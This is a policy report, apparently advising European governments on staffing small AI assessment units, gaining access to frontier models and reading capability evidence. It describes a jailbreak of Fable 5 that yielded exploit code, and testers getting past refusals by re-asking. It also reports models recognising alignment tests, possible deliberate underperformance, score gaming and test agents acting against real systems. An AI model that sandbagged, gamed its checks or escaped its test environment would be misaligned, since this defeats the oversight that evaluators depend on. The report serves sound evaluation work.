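Security clearances are harder to speed up. CFG gives no source for its estimate of 6 to 18 months, so a host should ask its own vetting service. If clearance takes 18 months, a recruit on a one-year contract, which the AI Office offers at first, would leave before receiving it. The unit should start vetting on the day a candidate accepts and offer a contract of at least three years. The official or the deputy head should have a clearance from the first day so that somebody can read the intelligence services' reports.

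Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The AI Office accepts only EU citizens, and Transformer describes political pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. dts Nachrichtenagentur reports that Germany wants to recruit top staff from abroad. Restricting every post to citizens would be a mistake for a country with few AI experts. A unit can reserve posts that involve state secrets for citizens and open the rest to everyone. It can also let engineers work in English if someone else writes for ministers.

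The competition will probably get worse. The AI Office was taking on another 38 people in July 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), and the 40 or so contract posts in the Commission's call are for 2027.

### Did the AI Office settle for junior staff?

CFG claims that the AI Office "mostly had to settle for more junior employees" because of bureaucracy and limited salaries. CFG cites the Transformer article, which confirms the low pay and slow hiring but does not describe the staff as junior.

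The office's recruitment information gives the claim some support. In 2024 the office required a master's degree and one year's experience. The 2026 call states no minimum experience for technology specialists, although lawyers need two or three years and paralegals two. These low requirements, and a pay scale that rewards experience so little, must attract many people early in their careers.

But minimum requirements do not show whom the office hired. In a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The reply gives no ages, grades or years of experience. CFG's claim is therefore plausible, but the evidence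 does not establish "mostly".

A unit can do well with talented people in their twenties if one or two experienced colleagues check their work. Rajkumar, for example, had only three years' experience, and Hogarth credited him with influencing many of Britain's boldest efforts in AI safety.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Suppose an engineer joins the unit from a developer and still owns €400,000 of that developer's shares. The engineer would have to stay out of almost every evaluation, not only those of the developer's own models, because a damaging report on a competitor could raise the value of the shares.

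The unit should therefore require staff to sell shares in AI developers. Shares in a private company can take months to sell, so a six-month deadline would be fair. Until the shares are sold, the engineer can build test software and explain how models work, but should not judge any developer's product.

Past employment is easier to handle when the recruit holds no shares in the former employer. For the first year, the recruit should not write or approve conclusions about that employer. They can still tell colleagues where to look for weaknesses, which is part of the reason for hiring them.

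Part-time experts need a rule about their other contracts. Members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel* argues for tolerating some industry ties if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial, because the best experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry. That may work for a panel of 60, but in a unit with one biologist, nobody can correct a biased judgement on biology. The unit should therefore apply the panel's stricter rule and extend it to research grants.

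Staff will also leave for industry. CFG considers it essential to have cooling-off periods, during which former officials cannot take certain jobs. A long unpaid ban would deter the people the unit wants, since many expect to return to a company. A narrower rule could bar leavers for six months from working on models they have tested and from lobbying their former colleagues. If this stops someone from starting a new job, the state should pay their salary for that time. For a specialist who costs €130,000 a year, that would be €65,000, which is tolerable if it happens once a year. Staff should also report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and lose access to its confidential material the same day.

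The British taskforce followed its ministry's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the government's rules on jobs after public service, and still assembled its team in eleven weeks. Such rules therefore need not slow hiring much, but negotiating a special arrangement for each recruit does take time. If the advertisement states the rules and candidates declare their interests before the interview, the host's lawyers can usually settle a case within a week.

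### Signs that recruitment is failing

If an important post is still vacant after six months, advertising it again on the same terms is unlikely to help. The head of the unit should find out where candidates are dropping out. If few apply, the cause is probably the pay or the nationality rule. If good people apply and then withdraw, the procedure is too slow. If they accept but cannot start useful work, too many of the unit's posts involve tasks that require a clearance.

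A fully staffed unit can also miss risks if its experts have similar backgrounds. Former security researchers tend to find security problems, and five people from the same AI company will probably share its view of which dangers matter. A unit in this position should fill its next vacancy with someone from a different field, even if a security researcher has the best CV.

A unit can easily overlook how much it depends on one person while that person stays. In early June 2023, the British ministry depended for its knowledge of frontier AI research on one man, who had interrupted his PhD and could have gone back to it. In a new unit, that person is usually the technical lead, whom developers call directly and whose reputation attracts recruits. A deputy should join those calls from the first month and know the candidates the lead hopes to hire next.

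## Getting access to models, computing power and confidential information

A unit's staff can test most frontier models in their first week, because developers sell access to the public. But with a paid account, they can test a model only after its release and with its safeguards on, and the developer can close the account at any time. Closer access lets the unit answer harder questions, but it requires more preparation and secrecy and makes the unit more dependent on the developer.

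| Access | Question it lets the unit answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What have other testers found? | Staff time |
| Ordinary paid use | What can anyone in the country do with this model today? | About $85 for one long attack simulation |
| Open-weight models on the unit's own machines | What can an attacker do with no safeguards and no supplier watching? | GPUs and an isolated network |
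| Use with safeguards reduced | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | An agreement, secure premises and harder tests |
| Pre-deployment access | What is about to arrive, and can the developer still fix it? | Secrecy, and staff on call for a short test period |
| Developers' confidential information | Would the developer notice if its model misbehaved? | Months of work alongside the developer |

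### From published reports to developers' own files

National units can use published reports at almost no cost, but the publishers can stop releasing them. The American testing centre CAISI assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and judged that its cyber capabilities were probably the highest of any open-weight model at the time. Any European unit could use that finding. By August 2026, Congress was asking why the centre no longer made its reports public, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

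Ordinary paid use is cheap too. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one attempt at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, the figure in the table. It is harder to be sure which model the unit has tested. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 block a request, the service sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice, but a tester who runs thousands of automated requests and overlooks the notices will record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's. When Fable launched, Anthropic also kept its customers' data for 30 days, so units should not enter confidential material such as a hospital's network plan.

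A unit can run open-weight models on its own machines, so the supplier cannot see the tests or withdraw the model, but these models are weaker than closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. For general capability, Epoch AI had measured an average lag of four months since January.

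A result on a closed model is therefore a rough forecast of what criminals will be able to run privately about half a year later. The AI Security Institute warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A unit can find out by testing each leading open-weight model when it is released. Safeguards will hardly hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the British testers got past this by asking again a few times.

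Only the developer of a closed model can reduce its safeguards, and the unit then needs a test hard enough to challenge the model. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A unit of twelve cannot spend five months on a test that a model may beat in an afternoon. It should ask for reduced safeguards only when it has a specific national question to answer or can join a larger institute's test.

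To get pre-deployment access, a unit also needs to offer something other testers cannot. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American government, the British institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A few more hours of the same testing by a unit in Lisbon or Prague would have added little. A small unit could, for example, offer to check whether the safeguards work in its country's language.

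The deepest form of access is to a developer's internal material. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators this access: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. A small unit should read the resulting reports rather than seek this access itself. It could reasonably ask for less sensitive information, such as release dates, so that key staff, such as its only biologist, are available when a model comes out.

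### What an access agreement should settle

The European Commission can legally demand access to some models, but a national unit needs the developer's consent. The unit and the developer usually set out their terms in a contract or a memorandum of understanding, such as the research memorandum between the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

The agreement should specify which models it covers, whether it extends to their successors, and what uses it permits. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations, may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Measuring how well a model attacks a simulated network serves defence, but a cautious lawyer could disagree, so the unit should get the developer's written confirmation that such tests are allowed.

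The agreement's secrecy terms should repeat the mandate's exception for serious and imminent harm and name the people outside the unit who may see the results.

A weak unit is most likely to concede too much over what it can publish. Anthropic lets Glasswing members share findings with security teams, regulators and the media, so a unit need not agree to keep all its findings confidential. It could give the developer ten working days to correct errors and mark confidential details, but no veto over conclusions. It should also keep the right to say that a developer refused or ended access. Otherwise, if the unit publishes no report on a new model, a minister may assume it found nothing wrong.

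Both the unit and the developer have security duties. The unit promises to protect the model and report any leak. The developer should state what it records when the unit uses its service, who can read those records and when it deletes them. The EU's talks with Anthropic over Mythos covered how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

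### Why developers agree

Developers benefit from testers who find faults they missed, and are more open with testers who cannot punish them. A small unit can make itself useful by reporting faults quickly and in enough detail for the developer to reproduce them, and by naming one contact person who can receive confidential material.

Politics matters at least as much. OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators also supported its commitments under an accord with the White House. While Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission its own new model and began contacting Member States, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. The offer presumably also brought OpenAI good publicity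 at a rival's expense. If one developer turns a unit down, the unit should therefore ask the others the same week.

### European access in 2026

The best-documented case in the EU is its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model on 31 May, but in June an agency spokesperson told Pulcini, in *Cybersicurezza*, that ENISA had not used it because the terms were not yet settled. The European side first had to arrange "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Some headlines had already reported that ENISA had access.

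On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed to Bloomberg that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was 102 days after the offer and nine days after Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. OpenAI was quicker to share its newest model. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), the Commission said that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra.

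Much less is known about national agencies. In June, Grimm's *Getting frontier access* found no published evidence that Europe's armed forces or security services were working with frontier AI. Such a search would miss secret use, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

The British institute's experience in the autumn shows that even a good reputation does not guarantee access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then reported that both companies might hold back their next models. The Trump administration had asked them not to share new models with the institute before release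 but had dropped this request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report. By December, the institute had published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The institute had the skills, track record and separation from enforcement that developers look for, but a request from Washington still put its access in doubt for several weeks. A smaller European unit should assume that the same could happen to it and would be less likely to be reversed.

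### The June withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 11:21 pm Brussels time on Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig,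 described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check the claim.

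Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more requests for harmless coding help than before. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5 was restored too. However, Bloomberg described foreign institutions' access to Mythos as still in limbo after the restrictions eased.

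The Dutch government had no advance notice. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, a reply to parliament, state secretary for economic affairs Aerdts (2026) wrote that Europe had no model of comparable quality. But Aerdts expected limited damage to Dutch companies, because the ban was short and enough good alternatives remained. The reply cites independent research showing that other models can often find software flaws too.

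The new Dutch cybersecurity act, in force since 15 August, requires government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to have a business continuity plan. Aerdts wrote that this plan must take account of the loss of a frontier model. The government does not write the plans for these organisations, but a unit could help by telling them which substitutes perform well enough for a given task.

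### What a unit should do differently after June

Fable 5 was available for about three and a half days before it became unavailable. A unit that had planned to start testing on Monday 15 June would have had no test results to give its minister for over two weeks. National units should therefore keep a short set of tests that they can run within a day of any release, and save the complete logs, because they may not be able to repeat the tests.

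All the unit's tests should also work with at least two suppliers and one open-weight model. The unit can check this once or twice a year by not using its main supplier for a day and seeing which work stops. Having two American suppliers gives only partial protection, since a single US order could apply to both. After an interruption, the unit should repeat any test that depends on safeguards. For example, the version of Fable 5 that came back in July refused more requests than the version Anthropic had withdrawn.

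The Dutch government also advises against relying on a non-European supplier's model to find software flaws preventively, because this creates dependence. Grimm takes nearly the opposite view and argues that weaker European models would leave governments exposed to attackers with better ones. Both have a point about operational use, but a unit that assesses AI has less choice. It has to study American models because the country's companies use them and its attackers may too. Losing access to one would delay a report, which is less serious than a hospital losing the model it relies on every night to check its defences.

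### Rooms, machines and European computing power

A small unit needs ordinary office computers for paid services, an isolated network for risky tests, and a secure room where secrets are handled on computers with no outside connection. The host often already has such a room.

The unit cannot completely isolate tests of closed models, because these models run on their developers' servers. It can still keep the simulated hospital and all the agent's tools on the isolated network, and allow one monitored connection to the developer's service. An open-weight model needs no such connection, so it is the better choice for tests that use real details of the country's systems.

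The size of the model determines how many GPUs the unit needs. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each provide 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves just enough for the text the model is working on. The 16 GPUs in the illustrative budget would therefore run one larger model, or two tests at once. Renting them is sensible for tests with public material, but for secret material the unit would do better to own one machine with eight GPUs, which would cost perhaps €350,000.

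Public European computing power can cover part of the rest. Aerdts explains that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking invests in large European computing facilities and makes them available to companies, research institutions and governments. A national unit could therefore reasonably apply. EuroHPC's network of AI Factories, including one in Groningen, also offers expertise and data as well as computing power. University clusters are smaller but often easier to access, especially if one of the unit's part-time experts works at the university.

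Shared computing facilities suit work that is large, planned and public, such as running a published test on ten open-weight models. They are less suitable for urgent or sensitive tests, because users typically have to apply for time and wait in a queue, and administrators outside the unit can see what runs there. The unit should keep unreleased models, attack software and maps of real networks off these facilities unless the operator can provide a separate, secured section. It should ask the operator about this option and the rules on simulated attacks before it needs the machines.

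For national security, Grimm makes the more ambitious proposal of building domestic computing clusters that have no outside connection and run the same American models as the US government. He cites as a precedent Trident, the nuclear weapons system that Britain controls but the United States maintains. Such a cluster would stop a developer from reading European secrets, and an order like June's could not switch it off overnight. But it would need regular new models from the United States, which Washington could block, and the developer would have to trust a foreign state with its most valuable files. It is an idea for large states' security services and would cost far more than a unit of twelve could afford.

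### Working without privileged access

A unit with only public access can still do most of what its government needs. For example, it can work out what a public finding means for its own country. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A unit could then measure how many days the country's hospitals take to install such updates. It would not need any developer's permission, and the health ministry could act on the results.

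The unit must claim only what its tests show. A model's refusal to help with an attack shows that its safeguards worked that time, not that it lacks the skill. A test of Fable 5 does not reveal what Mythos 5 can do, even though the underlying model is the same, and a good result in cybersecurity is not evidence about biology. The British institute tested OpenAI's models with safeguards removed and still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do. A unit that tests through a paid account should assume that its results understate a model's abilities even more, and should never write that a model is safe or incapable of something.

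Every report by the unit should state on its first page which version of the model the unit tested, when, through what kind of access and with which safeguards in place. If the minister asks about a model the unit could not test, the head of the unit should begin by saying so. The head can then report what others have found, estimate when an open-weight model might have similar capabilities, and name the hospitals or ministries that should prepare now.

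## Assessing frontier AI progress and its effects on the country

An assessment should start from a decision that a minister has to make, such as whether the health ministry should pay for faster security updates in hospitals this winter. That decision has a deadline and a price, whereas a unit could work for years on "How dangerous is GPT-6.2 Astra?" Without a decision to inform, staff who have access to models can easily spend months measuring things that no minister will act on.

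### From a decision to a probability

Once the question is settled, the unit gathers public evidence, such as other institutes' tests, developers' reports, records of attacks and whatever the country's own agencies know. It should look at the trend over at least a year as well as the newest model. Negele and colleagues note that many commentators found GPT-5 underwhelming in 2025, and some declared that AI was hitting a wall, even though the model's scores on several widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) were on trend.

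The unit then has to judge the strength of each piece of evidence, which can vary within a single report. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A unit can use this figure because it is a measurement with a stated margin of error.

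METR also judged that AI caused most of the acceleration. The unit should be more careful with this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The finding that employees felt about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model is the least reliable, since it comes from informal polls and interviews.

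The unit should run its own test only if a plausible result could change the decision. In the illustrative budget, one round of tests takes 90 working days and costs about €50,000. Suppose the public evidence puts the chance of a serious attack at 60 percent, and the ministry would act on anything above 20 percent. A test that could lower the estimate only to 40 percent would waste the time and money, because the ministry would still act. The same test would be worth running if the estimate were close to the 20 percent threshold.

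The unit's answer to a minister should give a probability, a date and the evidence that would change the estimate. If it says only that there is "a significant risk", each reader can imagine a different number. A better answer would be: "There is a 40 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack will close an emergency department by December 2027. We would raise this to about 60 percent if criminals began using models that can break into well-secured networks." The minister can weigh that estimate against the cost of acting, and the unit can check it a year later.

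### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A simple version of such a curve is:

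p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then reach 80 percent success only on tasks shorter than seven hours. A ministry that needs reliable results should therefore ask for the 80 percent horizon too.

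*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

This number measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to do them. Ministers will probably misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task. An employee who already knows the software would often be faster, so a task rated at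 27 hours on METR's scale may take much less time in a real office.

The tasks themselves are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores them, that they involve no dealings with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. The ranking of models and the pace of change are both informative, so his conclusion that the measure reveals almost nothing of substance goes too far. But he is right that a time horizon cannot stand in for a forecast of successful attacks, because somebody attacking a hospital does face consequences for a mistake that sets off an alarm.

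METR has begun to add tasks that require judgement, and models do worse on them. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The length of the time horizon is less certain than how fast it is growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

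### 270 hours or 89

If the horizon is 27 hours today and doubles every d months, it will be 27 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. The forecast depends heavily on d. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, nearly twice the recent doubling time.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| May 2027 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
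| November 2027 | About 270 hours | 89 hours |
| November 2028 | About 2,740 hours | About 290 hours |

In working time, 270 hours is about seven weeks and 89 hours about twelve days. Even rounding changes the estimate, since METR's exact figure for the older trend was 196 days, closer to six and a half months, which would give 98 hours instead of 89.

The unit should report both columns, because there are good reasons to doubt each and a unit that reports only one makes the choice for the minister without saying so. The faster rate describes current progress, but it is based on a short period and on the kind of task that developers train their models to do. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that it may be less general than it looks. The slower rate is based on six years of data, but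 models have already improved faster than it predicts.

Two columns also let a ministry compare dates instead of arguing about speed. On the slower trend, models reach 270 hours in October 2028, eleven months later than on the faster one. If a ministry wants to finish a two-year programme before models reach that level, it should start now on either trend. For a nine-month programme, it has to start by February 2027 on the faster trend but could wait until January 2028 on the slower one.

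The unit should not promise to settle the matter soon. In May 2027 the two columns differ by a factor of less than two, which is within the error of a single measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2027 the columns differ by a factor of three, and results from several models together should show which is closer.

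### Other indices and real work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly drew level a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These points are hard for a minister to interpret, but they are useful for checking METR's trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year are 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This is closer to METR's recent rate than to its older one, but the check is not fully independent because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

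The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An economist in the unit should take such a fast rise seriously. But Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, and a client who does not know which ones must check them all. The index also leaves out most jobs that involve dealing with people all day.

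Developers' own records provide a further check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents at a leading AI company still failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

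Naam takes such data as proof that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while an estimate based on benchmarks would be 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects how messy real work is. But OpenAI's figures show success rates at least doubling in seven months. A unit can fairly tell its government that agents are much less reliable in offices than on benchmarks but are improving quickly in both.

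### Reading the British test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview in April is a good one to learn from because the institute published enough detail for others to judge it. The test used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the target network.

A fair comparison between models depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the testers allowed each one. On the harder capture-the-flag challenges, every model had five runs of up to 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps can therefore be fairly compared with Opus 4.6's 16, but not with GPT-4o's final results, because the testers stopped that model at 10 million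 tokens.

The main result, three complete takeovers in ten attempts, comes from a small sample and is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The exact rate matters less to a defender when an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30 percent chance per attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), but only if the failed attempts go unnoticed, as they did in a simulation without defenders or alarms.

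About a month later, the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That is double the earlier success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size between two equally good models more than a third of the time. More informatively, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. One success is enough to prove that a model can complete a task, whereas a finding that it could not may hold only for one version and a few weeks.

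The April test did not show whether a model could break into a well-secured network. Zero Energy, a simulation the institute built later, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Given both remarks, a unit studying the risk to hospitals could ask how many of them have a capable security team.

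### What weakens a test

A benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models went from no successes on Zero Energy to complete success within one generation. Zero Energy can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but not which of the two Astra models is better. When a model gets an impressive score, a unit should check how many tasks remain unsolved.

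Replacing a test that is no longer useful takes a lot of work. Timing two people on each of 40 tasks that each take 30 hours would require 2,400 hours of skilled work, about a year and a half of one employee's time. A unit of twelve should leave such tests to METR and the large institutes, and write small tests about its own country's systems.

Testers can also underestimate a model because they did not try hard enough. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute expected it to do better with more. A unit that stopped at 10 million to save money would have reported a lower level of ability. The tools around the model also affect the result. METR first tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks, and begins the real test only after fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. This process takes at least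 one to two weeks, so a unit's overnight result usually shows only the minimum the model can do.

Scores can also be too high, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it publishes. A small unit should at least read every successful run on its hardest tasks in full.

The most awkward problem in assessing frontier models is that they increasingly suspect they are being tested. The UK institute, AISI, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure does not show whether this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but evaluators cannot assume that it didn't. Good behaviour in such a test is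 therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, whereas one that declines to deceive its operator may have declined because it recognised the test. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. A unit should therefore give extra weight to incidents from ordinary use, make its tests resemble real work as closely as possible, and tell ministers when a reassuring finding holds only if the model did not recognise the test.

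Agents under test have also acted outside their test environments, against real people and systems. After its own incident, the British institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests and did not resume most testing until around the end of September. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. The institute has also found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so a unit should not rely on a second AI model to watch the one under test. An isolated network protects outsiders even when monitoring misses what the agent is trying to do.

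### From capability to national impact

Whether an AI capability becomes a national problem depends on the country's own circumstances. The unit has to find out who is exposed, what defences already exist, how fast attackers or employers will adopt the new models, and whether the government can act in time. For hospitals, the cybersecurity agency and the health ministry hold most of this information. The numbers in the following example are invented, but a real unit could obtain all of them except the size of AI's effect.

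Suppose a country has 120 hospitals, and 60 of them take more than two weeks to install critical updates on systems that anyone can reach from the internet. The unit asks these 60 exposed hospitals about their defences and learns that 35 have staff who watch the network at night and can cut off an infected system. The other 25 resemble the weakly defended network in the April test.

The unit can also assess how quickly attackers are adopting AI. In November 2026, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of this rise may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks, but it would be unwise to assume that all of it does. The unit can also estimate when criminals will be able to privately run models comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was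 in use by September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber skills, they will match it between January and April 2027. They may take longer, because nobody knows whether they will repeat such a large jump.

To turn this into a probability, the unit starts from past attacks. Suppose cyberattacks closed three emergency departments in the last five years. With 120 hospitals, that is a risk of 0.5 percent per hospital per year. The cybersecurity agency thinks the 25 weak hospitals run twice the average risk, or 1 percent. The unit's best guess is that AI will double that risk over the coming year, but it also calculates the results if AI makes no difference or quadruples the risk.

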